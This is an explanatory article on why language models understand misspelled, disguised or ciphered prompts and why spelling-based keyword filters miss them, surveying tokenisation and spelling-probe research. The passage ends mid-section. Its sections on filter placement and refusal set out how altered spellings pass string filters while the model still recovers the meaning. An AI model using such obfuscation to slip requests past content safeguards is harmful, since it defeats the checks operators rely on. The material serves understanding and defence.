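# Why language models can read obfuscated prompts, and why keyword filters miss them

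## What does a language model receive when a prompt has been disguised?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. The user types a request, known as a prompt, and the model produces a reply piece by piece. Language models often give a sensible answer to a question full of misspellings or jumbled letters, and sometimes to a message in a simple cipher.

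An obfuscated prompt is a request whose written form someone has changed, by accident or on purpose, while its meaning remains recoverable. A tired user on a small keyboard and a person trying to get around a content rule may produce the same text, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone which of them wrote it. This matters for safety because many services screen prompts with a simple program that looks for forbidden words by their spelling before the prompt reaches the model. A changed spelling can get past that program and still leave the model with enough to work out the sentence.

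### From typed characters to a prediction

A computer stores a harmless prompt such as "When should I water the roses in my garden?" as numbers, not as the letter shapes shown on the screen. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), explains that the Unicode standard gives every character a number, called its code point, and leaves the visible shape to the font. The small letter a has the same code point in Times Roman and in Courier. An encoding called UTF-8 then writes each code point as one to four bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Each plain English letter takes one byte.

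The model receives the text as a sequence of numbers. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and otherwise parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The most common method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), builds that vocabulary in advance by joining pieces that frequently appear next to each other. The tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200,000 entries. Most English words have their own entry, which usually includes the space before the word, so the garden question probably becomes ten tokens, one for each of its nine words and one for the question mark. The tokeniser splits rarer words into pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models handle split words, gives the example of "unhappiness", which a tokeniser might cut into "un", "h" and "appiness".

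The model therefore receives a list of about ten whole numbers. Jurafsky and Martin print such a list for a nonsense sentence; it begins 11865, 8923, 11. Nobody could tell from these numbers how the words are spelled. In *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained only on text has access only to one-dimensional sequences of symbols and the contexts in which they occur. On their account, such a model cannot perceive what the letter c looks like, although it can learn from other text that a c is round with a gap on the right. It therefore can't recognize an oddly accented word by its look, as a person can.

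The model looks up each token number in a large table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and the model learns these numbers during training. The model also needs information about the tokens' positions, because "roses in my garden" and "garden in my roses" use the same rows. The embeddings, combined with this position information, then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more in the models that Jurafsky and Martin describe.

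A layer has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. For example, it can bring information from "should I" to "water", which marks "water" as a verb. Only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward part passes each position's list of numbers separately through a small network, which is the same for every position in the layer. Earlier research that Kaplan and colleagues build on treats this part as a kind of memory, from which the model can add learned facts about a word to the information already at that position.

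Both parts add their output to the existing list of numbers rather than replacing it. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state. The hidden state for "garden" starts as little more than the table entry, and layer by layer it gains information about the roses and the watering. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and selects a next token, perhaps "Early" or "In". It appends that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

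BPE tokenisers normally start from the 256 possible byte values, so they can turn any string a user types into tokens. A misspelled word therefore reaches the model as different numbers from the correct spelling, rather than as a blank.

### What a change to the writing preserves

Researchers who test models on damaged text usually classify the damage by the size of the unit it affects. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) distinguishes changes to characters, words and sentences, and *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) defines six types of change at the level of characters, words and tokens. This is convenient for designing experiments, but for understanding how a disguised prompt is recovered, it is more useful to ask what a change leaves intact, because people and models can only use what is left.

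| Change | "garden" becomes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling or letter swap | gadren | Nearly all the letters, nearly in order |
| Look-alike characters | gârdên | The appearance, to a human eye |
| Inserted space or invisible character | gar den | Every letter, in order |
| Scrambled letters | gdearn | The set of letters, with the first and last in place |
| Replaced word | frandle | The rest of the sentence |
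| Encoding or cipher | hbsefo | Everything, for a reader who knows or can work out the rule |

Misspellings are the most studied of these disguises, and some are more informative than others. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* imitates human error with a program that replaces, inserts, deletes or transposes letters, favouring longer words and certain positions within a word. Models performed differently on these typos than on naively random ones. A plausible reason is that some wrong letters hint at the intended one. *How Perturbations Propagate* replaces some letters with a neighbouring key on the keyboard and others with a random character, and only the neighbouring key gives such a hint.

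Look-alike characters can change the input a program receives while leaving the text easy for a person to read. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) includes "times" written as "tīmês", which a person reads without effort. The Cyrillic letter а looks the same as the Latin a in most fonts but has a different code point, so substituting it changes the text's bytes and therefore its tokens.

Inserted characters interrupt a word but keep its word form (its letters and their order). A simple example is a space inside a word. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered copies of a text for testing, can also insert the invisible control characters that computers use to mix left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. These can make the order of characters on the screen differ from the order in which the computer stores them.

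Scrambling keeps a word's letters but changes their order. Text with the letters inside each word shuffled is popularly called "typoglycemia", and *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) uses it as the starting point for a study of language models. Scrambling overlaps with misspelling, since "gadren" could be either.

Replacing a word removes its letters, so a reader has to infer it from the surrounding words. In "When should I water the roses in my frandle?", those words leave only a short list of guesses. An invented word is recognisably odd, but a real word used in the wrong place gives no such sign. *perturber* catalogues confusions such as "its" for "it's" and warns that a model may treat the wrong word as the intended one.

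Ciphers and encodings are the reverse case. In "hbsefo", each letter of "garden" has moved one place along the alphabet, so every letter is different but no information is lost. A cipher applies a rule to conceal the text, while an encoding such as Morse code applies a public rule for a practical purpose. In both cases, recovering the original depends on the rule, not on any resemblance between the two texts.

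Even ordinary capitalisation, which no human reader would regard as a disguise, can change the model's input. Jurafsky and Martin note that GPT-4o's tokeniser encodes "anyhow" as one token when it is in lower case and follows a space, but as two, "Any" and "how", when it is capitalised at the start of a sentence.

### Where a string filter sits

In programming, a string is a sequence of characters. A string filter, or keyword filter, blocks text that contains a listed word or pattern. Such filters are ordinary commercial products. *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes one that holds up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each. It looks for exact matches in prompts and in the model's responses, and can either block the text or only report the match. Customers use it, for example, to keep profanity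 or competitors' names out of conversations.

Products differ in what they count as a match. Microsoft lets customers enter a regular expression, a pattern of characters that can cover, say, both "garden" and "gardens". The filter described in *Denied words*, a chatbot vendor's help page, ignores capitals and punctuation, so "crypto!" matches the entry "crypto". It doesn't count partial matches, so "cryptography" goes through. All of these rules concern characters. Microsoft also runs a different kind of filter on prompts and replies, a content filter made up of classification models, which are programs trained on examples to sort text into categories.

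A string filter checks the text that the user typed, not the tokens that the model computes from. Suppose a furniture shop's filter blocks "garden" because a rival is called Garden House, and a customer types "When should I water the roses in my gadren?" The filter finds no match and lets the prompt pass. The tokeniser doesn't produce the usual token for "garden" either, but the model computes hidden states from the unfamiliar pieces of "gadren" and the eight intact words before them, and it may well reply with advice on watering a garden.

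The keyword filter and the language model received the same string, but the filter did not find the word "garden" in it, while the model answered a question about a garden. The tokeniser, the model's layers and the filter's design each explain part of this difference.

### Recovering, obeying and refusing

A helpful reply about the roses is evidence that the model has recovered the meaning of a damaged word and carried out the request. When the model's developers want it to decline a request, it must also recognize that it should refuse. A model can succeed at one of these three tasks and fail at another, and it is easy to mistake an experiment that measures one for evidence about another.

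Kaplan and colleagues measured word recovery without asking the model to answer questions. They took words that normally have a single token, swapped two adjacent letters or added or deleted one, and then checked at each layer whether the hidden state of the word's last token was closest to the embedding of the correctly spelled word. *LANTERN* (2026) puts typos into 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the words in a question and tests whether the model still picks the right answer. This is a less direct test of recovery, because the model may reason badly about a question it read correctly, or may find the right answer using only the undamaged words.

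*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined refusal in three openly available chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the marker tokens that chat software adds after it. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the end of the markers they grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused showed this difference clearly. Their hidden states grouped with those of other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, but with those of refused harmful requests at the end of the markers.

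Groupings of this kind are only correlations, so the researchers also changed the hidden states directly. They subtracted the average hidden state of harmless instructions from that of harmful ones to get a "harmfulness direction", and they obtained a separate direction for refusal. Then they gave the models harmless instructions, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", and asked after each whether the prompt could cause harm. The models normally answer no, but they tended to answer yes when the researchers pushed their hidden states along the harmfulness direction. When pushed along the refusal direction, they still answered no, although the same push made them refuse in other tests. This is good evidence that these models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. However, the models are small by current standards and the study did not test changed spelling, so it does not show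 whether a model represents a scrambled harmful request as harmful in the same way.

If a model declines to answer the rose question when it is written in cipher, it may have failed to decode the text, or it may have decoded every word and refused because ciphers resemble prompts it was trained to decline. The refusal looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a separate test of whether the model can recover the text, such as asking it to write the question in plain English.

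## What does a tokeniser do with a changed word?

When the furniture shop's customer types "gadren", the tokeniser applies a list of joining rules to the characters in a fixed order, and the pieces that remain are the tokens. It does not look for the word the customer meant. Commercial tokenisers have many thousands of these rules, but a miniature one with five is enough to show every step of tokenising a misspelling.

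### How byte-pair encoding learns its pieces

BPE began as a file compression method, which Philip Gage described in 1994. It replaces every occurrence of the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes with a single unused byte, then repeats. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted the method to words. This version joins the most frequent pair into a longer piece and adds that piece to a vocabulary.

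Developers run this procedure on a large collection of text. Suppose the collection holds only twelve words: "garden" five times, "pen" three times, "sugar" twice, and "wooden" and "car" once each. The program splits every word into letters and counts each pair of neighbouring letters. The most common pair is e+n, which occurs nine times, so "en" becomes the first new token. The program recounts after every merge, treating each new token as one piece. It next merges a+r, which occurs eight times, then g+ar (seven), d+en (six) and gar+den (five). If the developers stop there, they have an ordered list of five merges.

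A tokeniser can even learn a typo, because only frequency matters. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the choice of tokeniser affects a model, points out that a tokeniser built from web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to have a single token for it than one built from carefully edited text. Most tokenisers also don't merge across the space between two words, so even a pair as common as "New York" remains two tokens.

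### From "garden" to "gadren"

To tokenise new text, the program splits it into its smallest units and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

| Merge | garden | gadren | g4rden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | g, a, r, d, e, n | g, a, d, r, e, n | g, 4, r, d, e, n |
| e+n | g, a, r, d, en | g, a, d, r, en | g, 4, r, d, en |
| a+r | g, ar, d, en | no change | no change |
| g+ar | gar, d, en | no change | no change |
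| d+en | gar, den | no change | g, 4, r, den |
| gar+den | garden | no change | no change |

"Garden" becomes a single token because every merge applies. In "gadren", the d separates a from r, so the second merge fails, as do the merges that depend on "ar". The r also separates d from "en", so the fourth merge fails. This leaves five tokens: g, a, d, r and en. Replacing the a in "garden" with a 4 does less damage, because the change is near the start of the word and leaves "den" whole.

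Other disguises split the word differently. An inserted space gives "gar", a space and "den", while a capital letter gives "G", "ar" and "den". The cipher text "hbsefo" contains none of the five pairs, so it stays as six single letters. A full-sized vocabulary would usually leave larger pieces, perhaps "ad" and "ren", but a change would still break the merges that span it, and the tokeniser would still join whatever frequent pieces are left on either side.

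The starting units determine whether there is any text the tokeniser cannot represent. If the vocabulary starts from the characters in a particular collection of text, a character missing from that collection may have no token. The tokeniser of T5, an older Google model, cannot represent curly braces, which according to Altıntaş and colleagues makes T5 poorly suited to many programming languages. Starting from the 256 byte values avoids this problem, because every character consists of one or more bytes. The letters â and ê take two bytes each, so "gârdên" becomes eight single-byte tokens in the miniature tokeniser. The model receives the complete spelling, although a token for half of an accented letter carries very little information by itself.

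### Ten ways to spell one word

The miniature vocabulary has 261 tokens, made up of the 256 bytes and five tokens made by merging. There are ten ways to split "garden" into these tokens. One is the single token "garden", and the other nine combine a split of the first half (gar, g+ar or g+a+r) with a split of the second half (den, d+en or d+e+n).

The tokeniser always produces the tenth, which is the canonical tokenisation of "garden". The other nine are non-canonical. The possibilities multiply with each word, so a two-word text with ten spellings for each word has a hundred. A model trained in the usual way is trained only on the canonical sequence for each text. Its training data will have included g, ar, d and en in other words, but never in a row as a spelling of "garden".

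A misspelled word still gets a canonical tokenisation. For "gadren", this is the sequence g, a, d, r, en. When someone types into a chatbot, the tokeniser turns their text into the canonical tokens for exactly what they typed, including any mistakes. To give a model a non-canonical sequence, researchers have to bypass the tokeniser and supply the token numbers themselves. They do this to break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces without changing anything else.

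Ordinary training text gives a model some practice with related pieces. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Markus N. (2026) counted 22 different tokens in a set of variants of "strawberry" that included misspellings and words split at the end of a line. A model must learn to connect all these token sequences with the same word, and knowledge of spelling would help.

### Intact text in unfamiliar pieces

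In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models perform when the text stays the same but is split into different tokens. They tested instruction-tuned versions of three openly available models, meaning versions further trained on examples of requests and suitable replies: Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. They used 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering school science, general knowledge, common sense, reading and mathematics.

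The researchers gave each model the questions in three forms. The first used the canonical tokenisation. In the second, a program split the canonical tokens into smaller vocabulary entries, choosing uniformly at random among the possible splits. In the third, every character was its own token. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept, averaged across the benchmarks.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
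|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen answered 87.3 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correctly with canonical tokens, and 78.8 per cent when every letter was a separate token. That is remarkable for a kind of input it was not trained on. Models that scored higher with canonical tokens also kept more of their score when the text was split differently. Zheng and colleagues conclude that stronger models are generally more robust, but three models are limited evidence for a general rule.

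The percentages also somewhat overstate how much performance the weaker models kept, because a model can score points on multiple-choice questions by guessing. COPA, a test of cause and effect, offers two answers per question, so guessing alone would score 50 per cent. OLMo-2 fell from 93.8 to 60.2 per cent on it with single characters. By the measure in the table, it kept 64 per cent of its performance, but it kept only 10 of the 44 points it had originally scored above chance.

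All three models kept more of their performance on questions they answered in their own words than on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest this is because the models replied in canonical tokens even when the question was broken into pieces, so as an answer got longer, they had more normal text of their own to draw on.

### When finer splits hurt and when they help

Zheng and colleagues studied the size of the pieces separately using BPE-dropout, which skips each merge with a chosen probability. In the miniature tokeniser, skipping only the last merge leaves gar and den, twice the canonical length. Skipping a+r also blocks the two merges that depend on it and leaves g, a, r and den, four times the canonical length. The researchers grouped the prompts by this ratio of lengths and found that performance generally declined as the ratio rose. A plausible reason is that the model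 must combine more pieces into each word before it can use the word.

However, Llama-3.1-8B did better with finer splits on three tasks the researchers built in which the letters matter more than the words. When the model counted how often a letter occurred in a word, single-character tokens raised its accuracy from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent. When it had to produce words whose first letters formed a random five-letter acronym, accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.4 per cent. The largest gain, from 68.6 to 82.9 per cent, came when it had to choose the right description of a piece of program code.

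Scores on a fourth task, adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers, rose much more, from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent, but with a different kind of split. Llama's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. The researchers grouped them from the right, as people do when they write 1,000,000. Each group then stands for units, thousands or millions, however long the number is. This gain is therefore not evidence for splitting text into single characters.

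Single-character tokens don't help with every spelling task either. All three models scored lower with them on CUTE, one of the 20 benchmarks, which tests how well models manipulate letters, words and sentences. Llama's score fell from 68.0 to 52.7 per cent. Splitting a prompt into letters makes the letters easier for a model to identify, but it makes the words harder to identify, and CUTE tests both.

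### Why base models copy the mistakes they seem to find

A base model has learned only to continue text, without instruction tuning. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models questions split into single characters, the replies were garbled. When someone who liked to have guests asked for a recipe for canjeero, a kind of flatbread, one model began "I aam glade tio hear" and rambled on in similar spelling about having guests at home, so it had evidently picked up the subject. At best, about 32 per cent of the words in the base models' replies were among the 10,000 most common English words.

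The researchers then tested recognition separately from writing, using 500 common words and both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model a word split into single characters and asked it to repeat the word while correcting any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0 per cent, so the two recognised the words almost equally well. In another test, they gave each model a correctly spelled word such as "farmer" split into single characters, alongside a real misspelling such as "farme" in its canonical tokens, and asked which contained the mistake. The base model was right 48.2 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

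The researchers infer from this that both versions recover the word but treat its unusual split into tokens as a misspelling. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it follows an apparently misspelled question with more misspellings. Instruction tuning trains a model to answer in fluent prose even when the question is untidy. The second test alone does not establish this explanation, because a model that could not compare the two words would also score 50 per cent. But if the explanation is right, we would expect base models to give garbled replies, as they did.

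Further experiments narrowed down which part of instruction tuning matters. The team trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, several times on similar material, changing one feature each time. With a normal chat format, about 79 per cent of the words in its replies were on the list of common words. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels also worked. The figure fell to 7 per cent when the team removed every marker between request and reply, and to 18 per cent when they kept the markers but used them to divide a single passage that contained no real request. The model apparently had to learn from genuine exchanges that the reply is a separate text, and it needed a marker showing where the reply begins.

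Recognition itself seems to develop earlier. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through its training and measured how far the hidden state at the end of a programming problem moved when they cut the same text into different tokens. This shift shrank during initial training in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. The model's success on re-cut problems rose gradually over the same period, then jumped with instruction tuning. Its success on problems with the standard cuts jumped at the same time, so the later gain may come as much from better programming as from any new tolerance for odd tokens.

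### Languages other than English

English is a favourable case for this kind of test because it supplies much of the text used to build tokenisers, its words change form relatively little, and spaces separate them. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen on two Chinese benchmarks with single-character tokens, and it lost only 2.0 and 3.6 points. In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi published a much larger comparison, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. They tested 27 languages on six tasks with instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. They re-split the whole prompt, including the answer choices, and averaged the random-split results over five draws.

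Llama lost 23.8 per cent of its canonical score with random splits and 41.0 per cent with single characters. Zheng and colleagues had found losses of 12.3 and 20.6 per cent for the same model in English, but the two studies used different sets of tasks, so language may not account for all of the difference. Qwen3 lost 11.4 and 16.1 per cent, and Gemma 9.9 and 20.9 per cent. Gemma lost the least with random splits and Qwen3 the least with single characters, which suggests that tolerance of unusual splits is not a single ability. With random splits, all three models lost more on short written answers than on multiple choice, whereas Zheng and colleagues had found the reverse.

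The languages that lose most vary by model. As the splits became finer on a set of science questions, Llama's scores fell substantially in German, French and Portuguese. Qwen3's larger declines were in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian, and Gemma's largest were in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque. English scores held up comparatively well throughout. Ghosh and Jyothi also used the models' hidden states to match sentences with their translations, and Thai was the language most sensitive to finer splits in all three models.

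The researchers link the differences to fragmentation, the average number of tokens that a tokeniser produces per word. Further changes tended to reduce performance more in languages that the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces. This link breaks down when the tokens can hardly be split further. Qwen's canonical tokens for Gujarati are already close to single characters, and an average Gujarati sentence has only about 13 valid tokenisations, compared with roughly 10^60 with Gemma's tokeniser. When Gujarati science questions were split into single characters, Qwen3 lost less than 2 points, while Gemma lost more than 10. Qwen3's small loss is therefore not evidence of robustness, so the researchers kept Gujarati and several other languages out of their main comparison.

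Finer splits also make the prompt longer, which could itself lower scores. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science test with non-canonical sequences of almost the same length as the canonical one. Scores still fell from 78.9 to 71.1 per cent in Hungarian and from 78.3 to 73.0 in Arabic, but only from 88.0 to 87.9 in English. They say the gap largely persists, but averaged over 24 languages, the loss with sequences up to 5 per cent longer is about 2.8 points, compared with about 6.5 with unrestricted random splits. The splits do matter apart from length, but a sequence of nearly the same length probably also has fewer altered words, so the test doesn't show how much of the remaining loss comes from length.

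Extra training on varied splits did not make Qwen3 much more robust to random ones. The researchers trained it on English science questions, each split in 30 different ways. Across all languages, its accuracy with random splits rose from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent, but its accuracy with canonical splits rose slightly more, from 78.3 to 81.8 per cent. The model had become better at the questions but still lost practically the same share of its score to random splits. Larger models lost somewhat less. On a reading test, random splits lowered the score by 14.6 per cent for a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters and by 10.8 per cent for one with 14 billion.

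### What changes when the letters change too

All of these tests of non-canonical tokens left the letters intact and changed only where the text was split. A model that receives g, a, r, d, e, n needs only to join the letters to get "garden". If it receives g, a, d, r, en, it must also infer that two letters have changed places and that the writer meant "garden" rather than an unfamiliar name or foreign word. High scores on text split in unfamiliar ways therefore show that unfamiliar tokens need not prevent a model from understanding a word, but not how well it would correct a misspelled one.

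Jain and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B programming problems that either contained typos or had intact text split into non-canonical tokens. Surprisingly, the model solved more of the problems with typos. But the prompts with non-canonical tokens were also longer in tokens, so the amount of damage differed as well as the kind. The comparison therefore does not establish that typos are easier for the model to handle than non-canonical tokenisation.

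Altıntaş and colleagues tested text whose letters had changed. They trained 14 models of about one billion parameters that differed only in their tokeniser, and gave them simple questions, such as naming the capital of France. Native speakers of five languages had altered the questions in realistic ways. Compared with the unaltered questions, typos, missing spaces, scanning errors and similar noise reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 15 per cent in English and 21 per cent in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. These were small base models, but the researchers report that much larger commercial-scale models were only modestly more robust.

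One of the 14 models used a tokeniser that makes no merges and treats each byte as a token. It lost 4 per cent on English spelling and grammar mistakes, against an average of 11 per cent for all the models, but was hardly better than average on English noise. For this model, "garden" and "gadren" are both six tokens long and differ only in the order of two tokens. With the five merges of the miniature tokeniser, the two words share no tokens, so a model can recognise their similarity only if it has learned in training which letters the token "garden" contains.

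## How can a model know which letters its tokens contain?

A model receives the token "garden" as a single number that doesn't show its spelling. It can memorise a common typo such as "teh" because the typo often appears where "the" would, but its training data can't include every possible typo of "garden". To match a new typo to the right word without context from the rest of the sentence, the model must have learned something about the letters in the token.

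*The "spelling miracle"*, a forum post about OpenAI's older model GPT-3, illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment. Someone who knows English sits in a locked room with unlimited time and a vast collection of English text written as token numbers from 0 to 50,256, and must work out how every token is spelled. A version of GPT-3 nevertheless correctly spelled about 85 per cent of the tokens tested in the post.

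### How a probe finds letters in an embedding

Researchers look for this knowledge with a probing classifier, or probe, a small program that learns to predict a property of a token from the model's own numbers. To test whether a model's embeddings contain information about the letter a, for example, they copy the embedding table and keep its numbers fixed. They label each token by whether it contains an a, take equal numbers with and without the letter so that guessing would score 50 per cent, and set aside about a fifth of the tokens.

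The researchers then train the probe on the embeddings and labels of the remaining tokens and test it on the embeddings of the tokens they set aside, without the labels. Because the probe was not trained on these tokens, it can beat guessing only if the embeddings of tokens with the letter a have something in common. The researchers do the same for the other 25 letters. As a control, they also train the probe on random numbers instead of embeddings, because a probe that did well on those would be using something other than information in the embeddings.

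In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained their probe on a harder task, writing out a token's full spelling. They trained it on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others, giving it only their embeddings. It correctly spelled 31.8 per cent of the tokens from RoBERTa and 32.9 per cent of those from GPT-2, two language models from 2019. When random numbers replaced the embeddings, it spelled none. Some of this success came from related words, since training on "dog" helps the probe spell "dogs". When the researchers removed close relatives of the test words from the training set, the scores fell to 17.7 per cent for RoBERTa and 16.5 per cent for GPT-2.

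Itzhak and Levy also tried teaching RoBERTa to spell before it learned anything else. After 1,000 steps of ordinary training, it predicted missing words no better than a copy that had started from random embeddings. Ordinary training may quickly teach a model whatever spelling it needs to predict text, or exact spelling may help very little with that task.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, used the yes-or-no probe on a wider range of models. They reported a score of 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, where guessing scores about 50. However, Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that this figure appears to be for the letter z alone. The earlier paper's breakdown by letter supports this, with scores above 93 for the rarest letters, which were the easiest, but only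 83 to 86 for a, e, o and u.

Sato and Sasano corrected for a second problem, token length. Long tokens are more likely than short ones to contain any given letter, and embeddings contain information about length, so a probe can gain accuracy by predicting "yes" for long tokens. They therefore chose tokens with and without each letter so that the two groups had the same mix of lengths. They also trained their own small model, nanoGPT, on about 13 billion tokens of web text.

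| Model | Lengths not matched | Lengths matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| nanoGPT | 69.6% | 66.7% |

Matching the lengths lowered the score for each model by only three or four points, so most of the earlier finding still holds. The probe did best on short tokens. For nanoGPT, it was right 80.4 per cent of the time on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3 per cent on those of seven or more. The better result on short tokens helps with misspellings, because a typo usually breaks a word into short tokens.

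### What the tokeniser gives away

Because Sato and Sasano trained their own model, they could change the text it learned from. In one version, they gave every token in the vocabulary its own random spelling, so "she dreams she is dreaming" became "wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans". This preserved grammar and meaning, because "wij" always stands for "she", but "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer looked alike. In another version, they replaced each letter at random at each occurrence, which gave "xwe kmdaws dmj ie dkjsrumez". They trained nanoGPT on each text, once with BPE and once with whole words as tokens.

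| Tokens | Ordinary text | Substituted words | Randomised letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 66.7% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Whole words | 61.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The low scores for substituted words suggest that much of the model's spelling knowledge depends on regular links between how words are spelled and how they are used. The score of 58.2 per cent for randomised letters is harder to explain, because random letters contain no English spelling to learn. The probe did no better than chance when the tokens were whole words, so the extra information must have come from BPE.

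To find out how, the researchers built a tokeniser whose vocabulary contained every string of one to three lower-case letters, with and without a space in front. They shuffled the order of its merges so that the merges reflected nothing about English. The probe still scored 62.4 per cent after nanoGPT had trained on random letters split by this tokeniser. The researchers then replaced each token in the training data with a random one of the same length, which removed any pattern in the order of the tokens, and the score fell to 50.1 per cent.

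The pattern comes from the fixed order of the merges. In the miniature tokeniser with five merges, the token e never comes directly before the token n, because the first merge always joins them. The training data for a model that used this tokeniser would therefore never contain the number for e followed directly by the number for n. A full-sized tokeniser has many such gaps, and tokens that begin or end with the same letter tend to share them. As expected, Sato and Sasano found that letter pairs low in the merge order were split across a token boundary more often.

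A model can learn which letters its tokens contain without having names for the letters. It only needs to give similar embeddings to tokens that appear in similar contexts. The probe then learns from labelled examples which similarity corresponds to which letter.

### What English gives away

English allows only some letters to follow others within a word. For example, "ck" rarely starts a word, and "tch" usually follows a short vowel, as in "catch". One piece of a word therefore gives clues to the spelling of the next. To separate this effect from that of the merges, Sato and Sasano cut ordinary text into groups of three letters, so "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 80.3 per cent on tokens from inside words but only 50.1 per cent on tokens that began a word.

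The researchers attribute the 30-point difference to orthographic constraints. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is less certain. The probe learned nothing about the beginnings of words, which is odd because "ent" also limits what can follow it, and short words such as "the" and "and" were whole tokens with their own meanings and grammatical roles.

A word's meaning is another clue to its letters, because words with similar spellings sometimes have related meanings. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" all involve sliding, and "grab", "grasp" and "grip" all involve holding. A model that places such words near each other also groups words that share letters. To test this, Sato and Sasano used whole words as tokens and stopped the probe from relying on familiar letter pairs. For instance, if it had learned about the letter l from words with "sl", they tested it on words in which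 a different letter came before the l. Accuracy fell from 61.2 to 57.3 per cent. Some of this drop may come from words like "garden" and "gardener", which also share letter pairs.

Some letters are more common in certain kinds of word. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that about 12 per cent of American English words contain a y, but 85 per cent of adverbs do, so a model that can identify adverbs can predict y with some confidence. The four tokens their probe classified with the most confidence were "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically". When Sato and Sasano removed endings such as the plural "-s" and the past-tense "-ed" from the training text, accuracy fell from 61.2 to 58.2 per cent. Removing endings such as "-ly" and "-ful" as well lowered it to 57.3 per cent.

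Grammar alone doesn't explain much. Kaushal and Mahowald trained a probe only on estimates of each token's part of speech and whether it was a name. It scored 61.2 on their scale, well below the same probe's score with GPT-J's full embeddings.

### Learning from misspellings and spelled-out words

Training text also contains more direct evidence about spelling, because the same word appears as many different token sequences. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word such as "dictionary", counting all its forms and misspellings, would occur in over 200 different tokenisations in a large sample of web pages, books and other text. A model could learn each tokenisation separately, but knowing the letters would also let it handle tokenisations that weren't in its training text.

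They tested this idea by training simple word embeddings on text in which some words were randomly split into different tokens. With no random splits, their probe scored 63.2. The score rose to 66.0 when 5 per cent of words were split at random, then fell to 62.3 at 50 per cent, probably because each token then occurred too rarely in their small corpus. The modest gain supports the general idea that varied tokens teach spelling, but the experiment changed only how words were split, so it doesn't show how much real typos contribute.

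A model can also learn spelling from text that spells out words. Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, trained the largest version of Google's T5 on examples of words written with spaces between the letters. When they trained the whole model instead of only the part that writes the output, its accuracy rose from 65 to 90 per cent on rare words, but only from 66 to 68 per cent on the most common words.

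Rare words consist of pieces that also occur in the training examples, while common words are mostly single tokens that T5 had never seen spelled out. Training on spelled-out examples therefore taught T5 about the letters in those examples' tokens but little about the letters in others. Sato and Sasano could not rule out that word lists and similar material in ordinary web text contribute to models' knowledge of spelling in the same way.

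Much larger models spell nearly perfectly, at least in English. Liu and colleagues found that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, spelled at least 99 per cent of English words correctly after seeing 20 examples, but only 63 per cent of Thai words.

### Spelling a word and editing it

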